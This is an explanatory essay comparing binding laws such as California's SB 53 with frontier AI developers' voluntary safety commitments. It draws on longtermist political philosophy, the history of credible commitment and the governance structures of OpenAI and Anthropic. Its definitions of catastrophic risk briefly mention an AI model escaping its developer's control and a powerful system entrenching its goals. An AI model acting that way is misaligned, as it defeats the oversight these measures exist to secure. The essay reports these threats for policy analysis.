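# Binding rules or developers' own choices: which better reduces catastrophic risk from AI?

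## What counts as a binding rule and what as a developer's choice?

A handful of companies build the most capable AI systems, and much of the danger in those systems depends on what people inside the companies decide. Since 2023 governments have tried to influence those decisions, at first mostly by collecting promises and lately by passing laws as well. People who fear a catastrophe disagree about which approach deserves more effort. Some want rules that apply to every developer, with penalties for breaking them. Others expect laws to come late or be badly drafted, and look to what the companies will do voluntarily. The two approaches are harder to compare because people use "commitment", "framework" and "regulation" for arrangements that differ greatly in how binding they are.

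### The risk and the decisions behind it

Here, catastrophic risk from AI means the chance that AI causes mass death or an irreversible loss of human control. The cause can be misuse, such as using a model to help make a biological weapon, or the system's own behaviour. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Based on evidence from before December 2025, they judged that AI systems at the time lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in relevant areas, such as working without supervision.

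California's SB 53, the first American statute on the safety of frontier AI, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the incident must also take one of a few forms: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from the control of its developer or user. Fifty deaths is far less severe than humanity losing control for good, but a court can count deaths and dollars and could hardly rule on whether such a loss had happened. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that the same figures appear in a draft federal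 bill that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has shared with members of Congress.

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A general-purpose model can write, program and answer questions across many fields. The American companies usually named are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. SB 53 sets its threshold at models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, and it reserves its heavier duties for "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. The group is small because developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, by Bengio and colleagues' estimate.

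Five decisions inside such a company carry most of the risk.

- What to train, and when to start. A model that nobody trains cannot hurt anyone.
- How to test it, since a dangerous ability that the tests miss goes out with the product.
- Whether to use it inside the company before or without public release, which people in the field call internal deployment. An internal model can slip its controls, or help to build a more capable successor, before any outsider has seen it.
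- Whether to release it, and in what form. If the company publishes the model's weights (the numbers that training has set, and that make the model what it is), it cannot recall them.
- How to secure those weights against theft.

In his November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, linked the dangers of AI to developers' decisions. Amodei (2026) wrote that whether somebody can misuse a system to build a weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and how it tests them. Whether people lose control of a model, he wrote, depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well researchers can look inside it, and whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back when something looks wrong.

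A statute and a company's own policy both act on the people who decide whether to train, test, use, release and guard a model, rather than on the model itself. The comparison is therefore between two ways of changing the same decisions, and a rule that doesn't change them hasn't reduced any risk.

### From private practice to a licence

Private practice, meaning what a company does without having told anyone it would, is at one end of the range. In November 2026 Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model (the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data) by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how far a model behaves as its makers intend). Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes the announcement. No law required the delay, and Anthropic could have ended it at any time.

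A published policy constrains the company a little more. In a frontier safety framework, a developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Frameworks often contain if-then commitments, which commit the developer to specified safeguards or a halt if a model shows a specified capability. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025. Outsiders can compare a company's conduct with its framework, though the company remains free to change the framework.

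Companies can also make pledges jointly. Ee and O'Brien's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* describes the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched in July 2023 to develop good practice and support standardised tests. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic now plan to go further by setting up their own safety standards body, without government oversight, which they hope to launch by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

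Five days before the Forum's launch, seven companies made promises to the Biden White House, including one to test whether models could help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. If a company breaks a pledge to a government, officials can remember that when they next draft a law or award a contract. The White House Accord, the non-binding agreement on safety controls and audits that six companies and President Trump signed on 29 September 2026, is also a pledge to a government. Frameworks, joint pledges and pledges to governments are all voluntary commitments, meaning public promises that no statute required the developer to make.

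Government pressure, meaning official requests or threats that change a developer's conduct without a settled rule behind them, is harder to classify. For example, Democratic committee leaders in the House of Representatives have asked five frontier companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detection. A company that ignored the request would break no law, but it might still comply because Democrats take over the committees and their subpoena power in January 2027, as National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* points out.

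Binding rules are requirements set by law that an outside authority can enforce with penalties or orders. The mildest kind requires disclosure. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, the law requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework and report critical safety incidents to a state office, and the Attorney General can sue over violations, with penalties of up to $1 million for each.

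Besides requiring disclosure, a law can set standards for some of what a developer must do about the risk. The European Union's AI Act combines duties to evaluate models, assess the large-scale risks they pose and report incidents. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found this combination outside the EU only in bills that Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria had drafted but not enacted, while Japan, Singapore and India relied on evaluations that their governments run or publish and imposed no duty on the companies.

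Under a licensing rule, a developer may not act until an authority has agreed. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a Democratic member of Congress's plan to require federal approval before high-risk systems are released. She has published it as a framework but has not introduced a bill. The requirement could also apply earlier, at training. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), an academic proposal, would let developers train potentially risky frontier systems only if they submit to oversight, and would make access to the newest chips depend on taking part.

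Most real arrangements combine binding rules with developers' choices. SB 53 requires a large developer to write a frontier framework and comply with it, and forbids false statements about compliance. The legislature recorded in the statute that major developers had already made such frameworks an industry practice. The developer still chooses the contents, and may change them if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) explains that under Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, government agencies design the procedure and companies decide whether to take part. The procedure contemplates 30 days of government access to a model before its wider release.

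Promises can also be a step toward law. The Accord itself includes a sentence suggesting that codifying its steps may make sense over time, which the National Law Review considers the most interesting in the document. Some developers now ask for legislation. "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law," Amodei wrote in the November essay, in a passage that Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reproduces from Axios. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, answered that the plan was "regulatory capture" and would impose fixed costs that large companies can absorb but small ones cannot. Whatever its motive, a company that lobbies for a statute is making a developer's choice, but any effect of that choice would come through a binding rule.

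### Five tests for any measure

Calling a measure "binding" indicates who can enforce it, but not how much it reduces catastrophic risk. Whether the measure is a statute or a chief executive's promise, its effect on risk depends on which developers and decisions it covers, how much it demands of them, whether developers comply, whether it takes effect in time, and whether it lasts.

Voluntary measures look weakest on coverage, since a promise covers only those who make it. Laws can leave gaps too. The California legislature stated in SB 53 that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may then need further legislation. How much such a gap matters depends on the kind of risk. For a weakest-link risk, which depends mainly on the least careful actor, excellent conduct at four companies does little if a fifth is reckless. A measure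 can also cover the right companies but not the most important decision. Ee and O'Brien noted that the 2023 promises included testing by people who try to make a model misbehave, but no explicit account of how the results would affect the decision to release it.

A law does not necessarily demand more of developers than their own commitments do. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe the thresholds it uses for dangerous capabilities, but lets the developer choose them. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) acknowledges that frontier companies have invested more in safety than any law required, including in test protocols and capability thresholds. It also judges their voluntary commitments to have the weakest institutional design of the governance arrangements it compares, because the companies alone define the risks, choose the criteria and revise the terms. Both judgements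 can be true, because a company may do a great deal this year without being bound to do the same next year.

Outsiders often cannot tell whether a company has followed a rule or kept a promise. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September 2026 to match Anthropic's promise to give independent evaluators the same access as an employee. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed these voluntary agreements but concluded that they fell short of the pledge. A statute does not remove this difficulty, because officials cannot fine a company for a breach they never learn about. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from an advocacy group, objects that enforcement of the Californian law will have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers' tips and the Attorney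 General's suspicions.

A company can halt a training run in an afternoon, but eleven weeks after Amodei's first call to slow the frontier, in September 2026, the United States had passed no new law in response, according to Ya Libnan. Some forecasts suggest that this pace is too slow. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, report that AI able to train a more powerful successor by itself could, by some estimates, arrive as soon as the summer of 2027, though they reject the conclusion that it is already too late for policy to work. But Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma": a government that acts too early may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

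Statutes should do best on durability, since repeal takes votes and a company can amend its policy in a meeting. But a federal law can override a state one. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a Senate draft of September 2026 would give Washington that power and override state AI laws. Government pressure can be even briefer. A federal directive in June 2026, after which Anthropic suspended two models for all users, ended after 18 days.

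A measure can do well on most of these tests and still bind no one because it never takes effect. In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a stricter forerunner of SB 53. It was aimed at the largest and most powerful models. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, it would have required operators of large computer clusters to identify their customers and to be able to shut down resources being used to train an advanced model, and the Attorney General would have enforced it. The committee proposed amendments that included outside audits from 2028. Governor Gavin Newsom then vetoed the bill.

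After the veto, Newsom convened a working group, and SB 53 grew out of its recommendations. A later analysis by the California State Assembly describes SB 53 as "much narrower" than its predecessor and "very light-touch". Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) records that the bill became law, effective 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to describe their approach to using third parties for assessment, but does not require an audit.

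## Why would institutions shape the long run more reliably than individuals do?

Durability matters more the further ahead one looks. A safeguard that its owner can drop next year does little for people who will live a century from now. *Longtermist Political Philosophy* (Schmidt and Barrett, 2023), a chapter in the Oxford collection *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), develops this kind of thinking into a general argument about institutions. The argument concerns states, constitutions and laws at large, and whether it also applies to a field in which a few firms and officials decide is a separate question.

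### Longtermism, for people and for institutions

Longtermism is the view that improving the distant future is among today's most important moral priorities. The usual case for it has three parts. First, people in the distant future matter morally, and most philosophers see no reason to count someone's well-being for less merely because it comes later. Second, there may be a great many of them. Schmidt and Barrett repeat an estimate of 10^14 future people if humanity never leaves Earth, or about 10,000 for every person alive today, though they warn against trusting such figures. Third, people today can sometimes predictably improve that future, most obviously by preventing extinction.

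Most writing on longtermism has dealt with individuals, such as philanthropists deciding where to give. Schmidt and Barrett instead consider institutions, which they define as rule-governed social practices, from formal laws to informal norms. Institutional longtermism holds that anyone judging an institution morally should often give significant weight to its expected long-term effects. Justice and democracy can count as well, and in some decisions the far future may hardly matter. The view rests on a duty of beneficence, a moral reason to do good that other reasons can outweigh. The good that a law or a state does is therefore one central consideration in judging it.

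They give eight reasons to think this case may be stronger for institutions than for individuals. Four are about what institutions can do, and four are about philosophers' objections to demanding duties to do good.

### What institutions can do

The first reason is that governments operate on a scale no philanthropist can match. The United States federal government spent roughly $6 trillion in 2022, and that figure understates its influence because a state also makes laws and holds a near-monopoly on force.

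Institutions also have broad effects. A government that gathers information well, resists corruption and can organise collective effort will cope better with pandemics, international crises and climate change. A kleptocracy, which extracts wealth for a small elite, will probably cope worse with all three. So reformers can help a government prepare for disasters without knowing which one is coming.

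The argument for durability relies on path dependence, the way past events and decisions limit later ones. The United States Constitution still limits what American politicians can do, and many former colonies still struggle with dysfunctional institutions that colonisers left behind. Institutions can also affect which institutions come next. Schmidt and Barrett take an example from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson: when many people share in the economy, they tend to win a share of political power, which they use to keep the economy open. If a few people extract most of the wealth instead, they tend to take control of politics and entrench the extraction.

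AI may strengthen institutions' influence on the long run. The economist Bryan Caplan has suggested that AI-driven surveillance and life extension could let a dictator hold on to power for a very long time. An extremely powerful AI system could also fix in place whatever goals it started with. If either happened, the quality of the institutions and values in force at that moment would matter a great deal.

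### Objections that have less force against institutions

Many large goals need thousands of people to act together, and one person's contribution may make no difference. Critics of ethical vegetarianism argue, for example, that a single shopper who stops buying chicken may not change how many chickens farmers raise. Someone who tries to improve the far future alone could be in the same position. One function of institutions is to solve such problems by imposing taxes or binding rules on everyone, although they can face the same problem with one another, as states do over climate change.

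A common defence of the lone shopper is that she has a tiny chance of making a huge difference. This defence leads to what philosophers call fanaticism. Suppose someone must choose between saving 100 lives for certain and a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quadrillion. The gamble saves 1,000 lives in expectation, so a person who maximises expected value must take it, and will almost certainly save nobody. Many people find that absurd. A donation to a safety organisation may resemble the gamble. A government's decision usually has a much better chance of changing something, so its defenders need not rely on tiny probabilities.

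A more familiar complaint is that if the far future matters so much, a conscientious person might have to give up her career, her hobbies and most of her income for it. Few people worry in the same way about asking too much of a finance ministry. Institutions may also reduce how much each individual has to do by dividing up the work.

Impartial duties also seem to leave less room for friends and family. People expect a mother to favour her own children, but they expect her to set that preference aside when she acts as a legislator. Schmidt and Barrett take this point from the political theorist Robert Goodin. They leave open whether legislators may favour their own country's citizens, which is the partiality that matters most in practice.

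All four replies share a gap, because individuals have to build the institutions. A citizen who campaigns for a law may have as slim a chance of success as any donor, and the campaign could take up her whole life. Barrett and Schmidt (2022) raised this objection themselves in *Longtermist political philosophy*, the working paper that preceded the chapter, and answered that the worries still arise more directly and with greater force for individuals. That answer seems right for someone judging a law on its merits, but it is much less helpful to someone deciding what to do with the next ten years.

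### Three claims that are easy to confuse

It is tempting to read the eight reasons as one argument for going into politics. They bear on three separate claims:

- Institutions have larger and more lasting effects than individuals. This is an empirical claim, and historians and economists can test it.
- The moral case for weighing long-term effects is sturdier when the thing under judgement is an institution. A person could accept the empirical claim and reject this one, for instance because she thinks that states owe justice to the living and nothing to people who may never exist.
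- People who care about the far future should therefore work on changing institutions.

Schmidt and Barrett defend versions of the empirical and moral claims, but not the practical one. In a footnote, they explain that they are not telling individual longtermists to put institutional change ahead of other priorities. Nor would the practical claim follow from the other two. A government may control trillions of dollars, but a particular campaigner may have no prospect of redirecting any of it and might do more good in a laboratory.

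Barrett and Schmidt also became more cautious between versions. In 2022 they wrote that the case for longtermism "is more robust" for institutions, but in the later chapter they wrote that it "may be more robust". They also added "May" to the section heading "Institutions Affect the Long Run". Their definition first made the long-term future a key moral priority for anyone building or shaping institutions, but later required only that it be given significant weight. They describe their arguments as sketches that need further work, so citing these as an established result overstates what they claimed.

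### How far ahead, and how soon

The strength of the case depends on how far into the future we look. Medium longtermism, as Schmidt and Barrett call it, covers the next few thousand years. The economist Tyler Cowen favours such a horizon because he thinks humanity probably won't survive much beyond it. Full longtermism covers millions or billions of years and requires more assumptions.

One assumption is the moral claim that a future with more happy lives is better than one with fewer. Some philosophers deny this and hold that extinction would be neutral or even good, apart from its effects on people alive at the time. The other assumption is that the risk of extinction will later drop to a very low level and stay there. Philosophers call this the time of perils hypothesis, and it is controversial. Without it, protecting the present century does not have astronomical value. If humanity faces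 a 10% chance of extinction in every century, it can expect to survive nine more centuries, and removing all of this century's risk but none of the later risk raises that to ten. At a constant risk of 1%, the expectation rises from 99 centuries to 100. Either way the gain is one century, which is well worth having but far less than a billion years.

An institution can satisfy medium longtermism by leaving people better off a few centuries from now, if there are any people then, even if its effects last no longer. The case for preventing a catastrophe in the near future may not need longtermism. Schmidt and Barrett cite work by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that most measures against extinction pass the cost-benefit tests of rich countries even when those tests count only people now alive.

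A separate choice is whether reform should be urgent or patient. Urgent reform tries to set up institutions with good long-term effects, such as bodies that prepare for engineered pandemics, as soon as possible. Patient reform aims for good institutions eventually, even if that takes generations, and might work by making today's institutions better at experimenting and learning. Urgency makes more sense to those who believe the present is unusually influential, because if they are right, patient reform would come too late to take advantage of it.

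### Why rules hold: credible commitment

Path dependence does not explain why a powerful person would keep obeying a rule that has become inconvenient. North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, tried to explain this by studying the English Crown's debts.

A king who wants a loan has to convince lenders that he will repay, but once he has the money he has less reason to do so. He can win their trust by behaving well for years, or he can accept constraints that prevent him from cheating. North and Weingast wrote that they had very seldom seen good behaviour suffice on its own. The benefits of a good reputation come later, and a ruler in a desperate war cares little about the future. Suppose a king owes £100,000, and being able to borrow again is worth £10,000 a year to him. If he discounts the future at 5% a year, that ability is worth £200,000 today, so he repays. If war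 pushes his discount rate to 20%, that ability is worth only £50,000, so he defaults.

The early Stuart kings behaved much like this. In 1617 James I borrowed about £100,000 in London for one year at 10%. He paid the first year's interest, then refused to return the principal and demanded a renewal. The lenders did not get their money back until 1628. The Crown also dismissed two chief justices, Coke and Crew, for ruling against it.

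In the Glorious Revolution of 1688, Parliament replaced James II with William and Mary. Under the new terms, a monarch needed Parliament's assent to alter a loan and could no longer dismiss judges at will. Parliament represented people with wealth, so the Crown now needed permission to default from people much like its own creditors. Government debt grew from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, yet the interest rate on long-term loans fell from 14% in the early 1690s to 3% by the 1730s. North and Weingast argue that lenders offered more money at lower rates because the government had made its promises harder to break. They saw such rules as a complement to reputation, useful in the crises where reputation fails. The rules hold only if the main parties still have a reason to keep them. The king kept them because doing so brought him reliable tax revenue, and because he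 knew that Parliament had deposed his predecessor.

Other scholars dispute much of this. Sussman and Yafeh, in *Constitutions and Commitment*, a reply under the same title, found that the risk premium on British debt stayed high and rose in the decades after 1688, and that interest rates moved with wars and political instability. Stasavage (2002), in *Credible commitment in early modern Europe*, argued that having several vetoes improves credibility only when partisan interests align in certain ways. He read England's interest rates as evidence that credibility rose and fell depending on which party controlled Parliament.

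Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, conceded that many of the rules had precedents but defended 1688 as a turning point on other grounds. After the Revolution, Parliament stopped granting most taxes for the monarch's lifetime. Cox calculated that the present value of the revenue Parliament could cut off rose from about 7% of the monarch's income under James II to 69% under William and Mary. By 1695 tax receipts were more than double their average before the Revolution, and by 1700 they had tripled. The war with France must explain part of the rise, but receipts stayed high after it ended in 1697.

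Cox's version is more persuasive, because Parliament had claimed control of taxation long before 1688 and kings had found ways around it. The rule began to bind the king when a body with an interest in enforcing it could punish him within months. The evidence best supports the limited idea that enforceable rules survive emergencies better than good intentions do. It covers a few decades and one kind of promise, so it can't support claims about millennia.

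### Do very old causes still have effects?

Persistence studies look at longer spans, using facts about places hundreds or thousands of years ago to explain how those places fare today. Well-known examples report that the slave trade still holds back African development and that colonial boundaries still drive poverty in Peru. Schmidt and Barrett mention the field as the longest-range evidence for path dependence and direct readers to critical reviews of it.

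The main criticism is statistical. Neighbouring places resemble each other, so data from 200 towns may contain much less information than 200 independent observations would. Many things also change steadily across a map, as incomes do from north to south in Italy, and any two that do will look connected even if they are unrelated.

Conley and Kelly (2024), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, used simulations to show how often the resemblance between neighbouring places can make unrelated data look related. They scattered 250 imaginary towns over a square and gave each one a "historical" and a "modern" value, generated independently of each other. Then they tested whether the historical values predicted the modern ones. Researchers usually treat such a result as significant if its t-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error, is above about 2. Unrelated data should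 pass that mark around 5% of the time, but 38% of the simulations passed it when the test did not correct for the resemblance between neighbours.

They then re-ran a leading regression from each of 30 persistence studies in prominent journals, correcting for both problems. Two of the 30 effects were significant at the 5% level, and two more at the 10% level. In the earlier *Understanding Persistence*, Kelly checked 25 studies against spatial trends and found that the estimated effects typically shrank by more than half.

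Conley and Kelly insist that they have not refuted any individual study. An effect can be real even if the available data are too imprecise to measure it, and in their view the legacies of history could be overwhelming or trivial. We also don't need a regression to know that the American Constitution is still in force. Their criticism therefore doesn't undermine path dependence as an explanation of how rules survive, but it removes much of the evidence that old causes make a large, measurable difference to people's lives centuries later. A longtermist needs that evidence more than proof that an old document still has authority.

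### How often does the far future decide the matter?

The philosopher Thorstad goes further in his doubts than the statisticians. In *The scope of longtermism*, he asks how often the best option is best because its expected long-term effects outweigh anything the alternatives could achieve in the short term. He thinks this is rare, for three reasons.

Very large effects may be possible, but their probability usually falls faster than their size grows. If an action's long-run effect follows a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of ten lives, the chance that it saves more than fifty is below one in a million. Some historical evidence also supports caution about expecting large, lasting effects. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had regained their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s, and half a century after the bombing of Vietnam, researchers found no significant differences in poverty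 or consumption between the most and least heavily bombed areas.

An action's possible good and bad effects also tend to cancel out. A careless driver might kill the future founder of a world government, or that founder's chief opponent. Rome's destruction of Carthage changed history, but it is still hard to say whether for better or worse. And people can choose only among options they have thought of. There may be a way to spend $5,000 that would transform the next millennium, but a donor who has never heard of it can't choose it.

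Thorstad allows for exceptions, and his main one is a decision by a legislature. In the 1990s Congress funded the Space Guard Survey, which has since found about 95% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide, at a cost of $70 million. Avoiding extinction can have lasting effects, astronomers can forecast impacts far ahead, and Congress had a workable plan.

The asteroid case fits Schmidt and Barrett's view that institutions are better placed than individuals to affect the far future. But Congress could be confident mainly because the astronomy was good. It has the same budget when it considers engineered pandemics but much weaker forecasts, and Thorstad expects his doubts to apply there. His bombing evidence is weaker against institutions, because a city's recovery from the loss of people and buildings is a poor guide to how long a law lasts.

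The thesis he disputes is also stronger than institutional longtermism. One can agree that long-term effects seldom outweigh everything else and still give them significant weight when a country writes a constitution. But if he is right, the "often" in Schmidt and Barrett's definition covers fewer cases than it first appears to.

### Lasting institutions preserve mistakes

Durability is an advantage only if the rule is good. The dysfunctional institutions of former colonies have lasted, and Caplan's dictator would try to make his regime last. Schmidt and Barrett observe that people who gain from unequal power tend to shape institutions to serve their short-term interests, which makes the inequality harder to undo. The people who write a rule know less than those who will live under it later, so a rule that nobody can change will also preserve any mistakes its writers made out of ignorance.

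They reply by favouring what they call progressive institutions, which are good at improving because they allow experiment and learning. This is in tension with the argument from credible commitment, in which a rule works because it is hard to undo, because a government that can revise anything when it learns something new can also break any promise.

The English settlement suggests a partial solution. The king could no longer change the terms on his own, but he and Parliament could still change them together, which North and Weingast point out left room for action in a crisis. Parliament could also reconsider the bargain each time a grant of revenue expired. It granted William III the customs revenue for six months, then for another six, then for one year, four years and five. Neither arrangement helps much when the people who must agree to a change benefit from the mistake.

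## Does the argument hold when a few firms and officials decide?

The individuals in Schmidt and Barrett's examples, such as a shopper who stops buying chicken or a donor to a safety organisation, have very little power. In frontier AI, the alternative to a public rule is often a decision by a chief executive or a board, who control billions of dollars and have only a few rivals. The reasons for preferring institutions to a donor's choices may therefore not apply to a chief executive's.

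### Scale and the odds of being decisive

Governments are still much bigger than AI companies, but the gap is narrower than it looks. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public, reports that the company had raised $141 billion by June 2026 and had promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing. The federal budget is several times larger, but very little of it goes to overseeing AI models. The journalist David Sanger (2026) points out that OpenAI and Anthropic need more government approvals for a new data centre than for the models it will help create. A state's real advantage is its power to stop a company against its will, which matters only if officials use it.

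The worry about tiny probabilities changes more when only a few people decide. Suppose six people vote on whether to delay a model, and a delay needs four votes. If each of the other five is equally likely to vote either way, the sixth person's vote decides the outcome whenever exactly three of them favour delay, which happens 31% of the time. On the same assumption, a voter in an election with a million other voters breaks a tie about once in 1,250 elections. Even that estimate is generous, because if the others lean 51 to 49 one way, her chance falls to practically nothing, while the committee member's stays at about 32%. A donor is no better placed than the voter, since $5,000 is one part in 28 million of what Anthropic alone had raised.

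A chief executive who holds back a model for the sake of the long run is therefore not acting on a one-in-a-trillion chance. She can answer the charge of fanaticism as Schmidt and Barrett do for institutions, and so can a director or a senior researcher whose advice she usually takes. Someone who only hopes to hold such a job one day can't give that answer.

### Deciding for one company or for all of them

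Someone who can decide what one company does may still have little effect on the chance of a catastrophe. Suppose the risk is purely weakest-link, so that any one of six developers can cause disaster by cutting corners, and each has a 10% chance of doing so, independently of the others. The chance that all six behave well is 0.9 to the sixth power, or 53%. Making one company perfectly safe raises that to 59%, while a rule that only halves the danger at each of the six raises it to 74%.

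These numbers rest on the assumption that the rule reaches every developer and works, which favours the rule. They also leave out risks that depend mainly on whichever company is ahead, where one company's care could make a much bigger difference. But they show why collective action remains a strong reason to prefer public rules even when the private decision-makers are powerful.

Six companies can organise themselves more easily than a million shoppers can, because each can see roughly what the others are doing. Sanger quotes President Trump as saying of the White House Accord, "They're really going to be policing each other." But as Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, Anthropic will admit outside evaluators unilaterally and will slow frontier development only if the whole industry does. Governments also struggle to coordinate with one another. According to Sanger, the Biden administration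 needed about 18 months to get Beijing to agree to one sentence declaring that humans, not AI, should decide on any use of nuclear weapons.

### Companies are institutions too

Persistence is harder to credit to either binding rules or developers' own choices alone, because Schmidt and Barrett's definition of an institution also covers companies. A company has a charter, share classes with different voting rights, and procedures for its board. Its frontier safety framework is a rule about when to test and when to stop. If engineers expect their colleagues to refuse certain work, that expectation is an informal institution. Schmidt and Barrett write mainly about laws and public policies, but they also note that people may obey a law only where social norms support it. A developer's internal culture could therefore help a statute work.

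Private rules in turn depend on public law. Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are public benefit corporations, a legal form that lets directors weigh the public's interests against those of shareholders. Delaware law created that form, and without it a director who gave up profit for safety would be in a weaker legal position.

So asking who can change a rule, how quickly, and what they would lose by doing so is more useful than asking whether to rely on institutions or individuals.

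| Rule | Who can change it | What slows them down |
|---|---|---|
| A developer's safety framework | The developer | In California, a duty to publish the new version with a justification |
| The OpenAI Foundation's control of OpenAI | OpenAI, if the state attorneys general agree | Negotiation with two public officials |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, on its 2023 terms | Trustees and stockholders together, or a supermajority of stockholders alone | The supermajority, which grows over time |
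| An executive order | The president | Very little |
| A federal statute | Congress and the president, or two-thirds of both chambers | Votes in both chambers |

Some of the private rules are harder to change than one of the public ones. OpenAI and Anthropic have each tried to create a private rule strong enough to restrain the company, with different results.

### OpenAI's directors had the right but not the power

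OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money. Microsoft received a promise of future profits but no seat on the nonprofit's board, according to Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely’ from its mission* (2026). The directors had no duty to increase profits for investors, and on paper they could do as they thought best.

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft (Gioino 2026, *Harvard Law*). The staff held valuable shares (Time, *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*), and Microsoft and venture investors also pressed for Altman's return. He was back four days after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had removed him left (Stokel-Walker 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public,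 Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*).

The law firm WilmerHale reviewed Altman's removal and, according to the summary OpenAI published, attributed it to a breakdown of trust between him and the board rather than to safety concerns, though Gioino reports that safety was part of the reason and people often describe the dispute that way. WilmerHale also found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but hastily and without warning key stakeholders, and that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. The episode is therefore not evidence of how a board would fare if it refused to release a dangerous model and explained why.

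Altman's return to OpenAI shows that a legal right gives its holder little power when other people can leave and take what makes the company valuable with them. In Cox's account of England after 1688, Parliament could hold the king to the rules because it could cut off his money. At OpenAI, the employees and Microsoft had that kind of leverage, and they wanted Altman back.

Fried and Reiter criticize such boards more harshly in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026). They argue that both companies raise billions from investors who want profit, then let self-appointed guardians decide how much of it to give up. They compare the companies with Ben & Jerry's, whose independent directors kept the power to protect its social mission when Unilever bought the ice-cream maker in 2000. In 2021 the directors refused to renew an Israeli licensee's contract. Unilever overrode them the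 next year, gave the licensee permanent rights, and later spun off its ice-cream businesses. Fried told Gioino that OpenAI's directors also achieved the opposite of what they wanted, since Altman stayed while the safety-minded directors and several leading researchers left. That reading assumes the directors acted out of concern for safety, which WilmerHale denied. It also relies on very few cases, since Gioino counts only three companies that have ever had such guardians.

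In late 2024, investors supplied OpenAI with $6.6 billion on the condition that the funding would become debt unless the company converted to a more ordinary for-profit form. OpenAI could not convert freely, because state attorneys general oversee charitable assets. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, investigated for a year and a half and negotiated concessions, as he announced in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025).

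Under the agreement of October 2025, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation holds about 26% of the company but appoints and removes all of its directors. Bracy (2026) reports in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that a special share preserves this control even if the Foundation sells its stake. The Foundation's safety committee can halt a release even when the model meets the company's thresholds. Stokel-Walker explains that the chief executive, or someone designated in his place, ordinarily decides whether to release a model.

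Critics doubt that the Foundation will use these powers. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a hostile review of the agreement's first year, reports that only two of the Foundation's 11 directors do not also sit on the company's board. Fried thinks the directors are hardly more constrained than they were in 2023. He also predicts that if the structure makes it hard to sell shares to the public, OpenAI will ask the attorneys general to change the agreement. Even so, OpenAI could not change it without asking them. The safety committee's authority now rests on a document that OpenAI signed with an outside official, whereas before 2025 Altman's critics on the board had no such official backing them.

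### Anthropic's Trust restrains investors more than founders

During OpenAI's crisis, investors and clients asked Anthropic's general counsel whether the same thing could happen there, and he told them it couldn't, Time reports. Anthropic had already set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have no financial stake in the company. They hold a special class of shares that lets them elect a growing number of directors, now four of the seven. Schmidt and Barrett expect a legislator to set aside her private loyalties, and the Trust is meant to get something similar from people inside a company by ensuring that they gain nothing from its profits.

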